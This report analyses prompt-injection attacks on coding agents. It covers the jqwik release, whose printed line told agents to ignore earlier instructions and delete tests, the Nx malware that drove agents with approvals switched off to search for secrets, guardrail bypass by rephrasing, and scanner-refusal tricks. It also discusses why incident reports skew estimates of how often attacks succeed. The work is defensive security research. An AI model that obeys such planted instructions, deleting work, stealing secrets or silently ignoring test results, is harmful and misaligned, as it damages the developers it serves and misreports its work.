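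Repeating a test matters even when the operator sets the model to always choose the most likely token. Zhan and colleagues point out that the output can change between runs because the server processes requests in batches and the order of its arithmetic varies, so they ran each configuration three to five times. An operator who expects determined attackers would also need to let testers revise their payloads against the finished system, and would need to repeat the tests after changing the weights, the serving software or the prompt.

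## Incidents outside the laboratory

Operators can repeat a test hundreds of times, but the only record of a real incident is usually one user's account of one session. In May 2026, the Java testing library jqwik began printing an instruction to coding agents. An unknown number of agents read it, under whatever settings their users had chosen, and nobody recorded how most of them responded.

### The jqwik release

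Johannes Link, who maintains jqwik, published version 1.10.0 on 25 May on Maven Central, the main public repository for Java packages. This version printed a line with instructions for agents to ignore earlier instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. The line disappeared from terminals but remained in build logs and in the output that coding agents capture.

Other maintainers had already used their packages to protest. *Protestware for coding agents* recounts that in January 2022, the working code of the packages colors and faker was replaced with infinite loops. Two months later, node-ipc began overwriting files on computers with Russian or Belarusian addresses. Those packages directly caused damage, whereas the jqwik release only printed text, so any damage depended on the model and harness that read it.

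This also made the payload hard for security tools to catch. Scanners check for suspicious behaviour such as network calls and file changes, and version 1.10.0 added none. Checks on the package's origin would have found nothing wrong either, because the real maintainer had released that version in the normal way.

Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, noticed the line two days after the release. Dependabot, which proposes dependency updates, had brought in the new version. He traced the text to the package and opened an issue with the jqwik project. A second issue, opened 19 minutes later with Anthropic's Claude Code project, describes how the agent responded. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, warned the user about the instruction during the first test run, before doing anything else. It deleted nothing and traced the line to its source. It also saved a note about the text for later sessions on the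 same project, so further refusals there would not be independent evidence.

The issue includes sample output and a fingerprint of the package file, so anyone can check the payload, but it only summarises the session. OSnews, which is openly hostile to AI coding, describes the jqwik thread posts by the user who complained as AI-generated. If the user also used AI to write the report to Anthropic, Claude may have helped write the only detailed account of its refusal.

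Accounts also differ on how much warning users had. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) reports that the release notes did not mention the hidden behaviour at first, and that Link added a mention after the backlash. *Protestware for coding agents*, published three days after the release, reports that the notes warned against using the new version with coding agents. The accounts could both be accurate if Link had edited the notes by then. The warning would have done little for people who updated their dependencies automatically and never read release notes.

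### Whether any agent obeyed

The Executive Brief's *Jqwik’s May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests* reports that coding agents obeyed the line and deleted tests. The article summarizes coverage in The Register, and its only evidence is the titles of complaints that Link had closed. One title, "EMBEDDED MALWARE DESTROYED MONTHS OF WORK", could describe a real loss, but it doesn't identify a model or product, and the article cites no log of an agent deleting anything. Some developers discussing the case online thought the complaint was fake, though they had no proof either.

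Snyk's answer to whether the injection worked was "Mostly no", based on what people had reported by 2 June. TechSpot describes what a vulnerable agent could have done but doesn't identify one that did it. Another developer reported that GPT-5.5 in Codex ignored the instruction. None of these accounts documents an agent that complied, so the Executive Brief's claim is unsupported, though agents may have obeyed without anyone publishing the details.

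Claude Code and Codex both reportedly resisted the attack. Claude Code told its user about the payload, while Codex, by the developer's account, simply carried on, so a Codex user could have kept running the library without learning what it printed.

At the usual 95% confidence level, one refusal rules out only attack success rates above 95%. Even a hundred refusals by Opus 4.7 would be weak evidence of how often the attack works on a smaller model.

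The wording of the jqwik line also made the attack easy to resist. It opened with a stock phrase that appears in many articles about prompt injection, so models have probably seen it often in training. Its instruction was also openly destructive, since following it would undo the user's work. In the experiments on wording, instructions that openly broke a rule or displaced the user's task did worse than instructions that did neither. An agent that rejects the jqwik line might still obey a milder instruction to run one extra command.

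*Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026), published six months later, describes a test in which an agent read an error message from Cypress, a tool for testing web applications, to work out why a test had failed. The payload was a customer's note that appeared in the message. One of three open models acted on the note in 156 of 165 attempts, or about 95%, although the restrictions around the agent held. The payload, models and harness all differed from those in the jqwik case, so the result can't show how that model would have handled Link's sentence. It does show that Claude Code's refusal is no reason to assume test output is safe.

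The customer in that test had no access to the project's code. Many developers would think to check a new dependency before letting an agent use it, but fewer would realize that a customer's message could pass instructions to an agent through a failing test.

### Link's reasons and the softer replacement

Link had written months earlier that the harms of generative AI, including energy use, electronic waste and misinformation, outweigh its benefits. In the issue thread, he called the line "openly communicated resistance". According to The Executive Brief, he later said he had hidden it from terminals because he didn't want to see it himself.

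Batllet accepted that a maintainer might want to discourage AI use but objected to the destructive instruction, pointing out that it would harm the developer whose work the agent deleted. HD Moore, chief executive of the security company runZero, criticised the hiding of the instruction and the likely loss of tests that users had written themselves. Link told reporters that he was receiving threats and would not comment further until he had consulted a lawyer. Batllet removed jqwik from his project.

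Version 1.10.1 of jqwik replaced the instruction with a milder one. According to the user guide, the line now tells AI agents that they must not use the library and should ignore its test results. It stays visible in a terminal unless a developer turns on a setting that hides it.

The new line is less dangerous, but how an agent should respond to it is less clear. A developer might want to know that a maintainer objects to AI use, so an agent could reasonably stop and report it. Silently ignoring the test results would be much worse, because the agent might then declare a bug fixed while the tests were still failing. Deleted files would show up in the project's version history, but a developer who received untested code might take the fault for an ordinary programming mistake and never connect it with the injected text.

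### Demonstrations that many products can fail

Researchers have published many working attacks on coding products. *The Summer of Johann* describes findings that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in the first half of August 2025 on products including Codex, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers found critical prompt-injection flaws in tools from Cursor, GitHub and Google that year.

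In these demonstrations, a researcher chooses the target, revises the attack until it works and publishes the success. The results are good evidence that a weakness exists, but they are not a reliable guide to how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

Products often share a weakness because they share a design, as two 2026 disclosures about agents that work on GitHub illustrate. Comment and Control showed several vendors' products failing in the same way when outsiders' text reached an agent with access to secrets. GitLost showed a guardrail that blocked a request phrased one way but allowed it when phrased another way. This fits the wording experiments, in which a small change to a sentence could alter the outcome on the same model. A vendor that blocks the phrasing in a researcher's report may therefore leave the underlying weakness in place.

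Other demonstrations depend on a mistake in one product. One of Rehberger's August attacks stole a user's chat history from ChatGPT by having it load an image from an address the attacker controlled. ChatGPT loaded images only from approved addresses, but the approved list covered a Microsoft storage service where anyone can open an account. Removing that entry would have closed this route without making the model less likely to follow the hidden instruction. The attack would fail against the same model in a product without the mistake, and an observer might wrongly credit the model.

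The timing of a safeguard can also matter. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack using a tool that first offered random facts, then changed its description after the user had connected it. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the new description redirected a WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved, so the agent sent private messages to the attacker. An approval prompt at installation would have shown the user only the harmless description.

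### Attacks by real attackers

Real attacks can fail before any model can refuse them. In July 2025, an attacker inserted instructions into Amazon's Q extension for a popular code editor, telling its agent to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version to users, but the added code contained an error and did not run. An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune that the incident had affected no customer resources. The incident does not show whether Amazon's model would have followed the instructions, because they never reached it in working form.

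In August 2025, attackers published poisoned versions of Nx, a widely used build tool. An installation script checked the victim's computer for command-line agents, including Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It started any it found with their approval prompts switched off and prompted them to search for files likely to contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware uploaded its results to public GitHub repositories, which gave researchers a rare record of how the agents responded. Some carried out the search and others refused.

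The attackers' code was already running on the machine and sent its instruction through the channel a user would use, so this was not an indirect injection in the usual sense. A model trained to distrust files and tool output would have had no reason to distrust the source, and could refuse only because the request itself looked harmful. The mixed responses are therefore better evidence of the agents' willingness to help with theft than of their ability to tell data from instructions. Switching off approvals also removed a safeguard that might have stopped some of the agents that complied.

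Early in 2026, an automated attacker searched public GitHub repositories for weak build workflows. In one project, it replaced the instructions that Claude reads with its own, but Claude recognised the injection and refused. In other projects, it exploited ordinary flaws in the build scripts and didn't need to manipulate a model. A project with a highly resistant model could therefore still have had its secrets stolen in this campaign.

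News reports on attacks against AI tools often mix these two kinds of weakness. Fortune's article also covers attackers who exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents, that let them run code without logging in. They used it to steal login details and install malware. Counting such a case as a successful prompt injection would overstate how often models follow injected instructions.

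Some attackers try to make the model refuse. The Executive Brief describes a report by the security company Socket on malicious Python packages that open with a long comment addressed to AI security scanners. The comment contains fake instructions to explain how to build weapons, apparently to trigger the scanner's safety training so that the model refuses to continue before it reaches the malware. A model that refuses readily could be more vulnerable to this attack than one that ignores the comment and keeps analysing the code. The article gives no figures for how often the attack worked.

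Nakibly and Babo found 43 hidden-text attacks on GitHub. This is the clearest count of real indirect attacks, but it does not measure how many agents read those posts or how many followed the hidden instructions.

### Why incidents don't give a success rate

A well-documented incident can establish that something happens in real use, outside a tester's simulated environment. The jqwik release showed that a routine update can carry a payload into a coding agent's context, and the Nx records showed that some agents will search a victim's computer on an attacker's behalf. But calculating a success rate also requires knowing how many agents read each payload, and almost nobody has that figure.

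Published cases are also a biased sample. Let p be the share of agents that obey, r the chance that someone notices and reports a case of obedience, and q the chance that someone reports a refusal. Then

share of reported cases in which the agent obeyed = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × q)

The invented figures below show how much reporting alone can change the picture.

| | Payload that deletes files | Payload that quietly copies files |
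|---|---|---|
| Agents that obey | 10% | 10% |
| Cases of obedience that someone reports | 2% | 0.01% |
| Refusals that someone reports | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Obedience as a share of all reports | 69% | 1% |

Agents are equally vulnerable to a payload that deletes a developer's work and one that steals a password file, but reports would make the first look devastating and the second almost harmless. A developer who loses a week's work is likely to complain, while someone whose password file is stolen during an otherwise successful session may never find out. Companies that do find out may prefer not to disclose the theft.

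Users can report a refusal when the agent warns them about the attack, as Claude Code did, but they have nothing to report if it skips the payload without comment. Products that announce attacks will therefore tend to have more publicly known refusals, even if others resist just as often.

According to SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point reported that detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. A detection means only that a filter flagged some text, which may not have been an attack and which a model may not have obeyed. A filter that wrongly flagged one in a hundred harmless prompts would show a detection rate of about 1% even if there were no attacks. A constant error rate couldn't explain a fivefold rise, but a change in the filter or in the mix of customers could. The figures are reasonable evidence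 that security companies are seeing more suspected injections, but they don't show that agents have become easier to attack.

Old incidents also lose relevance as vendors change their products. A vendor may patch the route an attacker used, retrain the model or add an approval step, often without announcing which change stopped the attack. Someone who tries the payload a month later may be testing a different model behind the same product name. A failed attempt then shows little about how vulnerable the product was at the time of the attack.

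Researchers can learn more from an incident by replaying its payload under controlled conditions. The user who reported jqwik's line to Anthropic suggested adding the release to the company's tests, since anyone can download the package and reproduce its output. Nakibly and Babo replayed their GitHub attacks in this way. Such replays measure success rates for known models and settings, using payloads that real attackers chose. They omit payloads that nobody noticed, which may well include the most successful ones.
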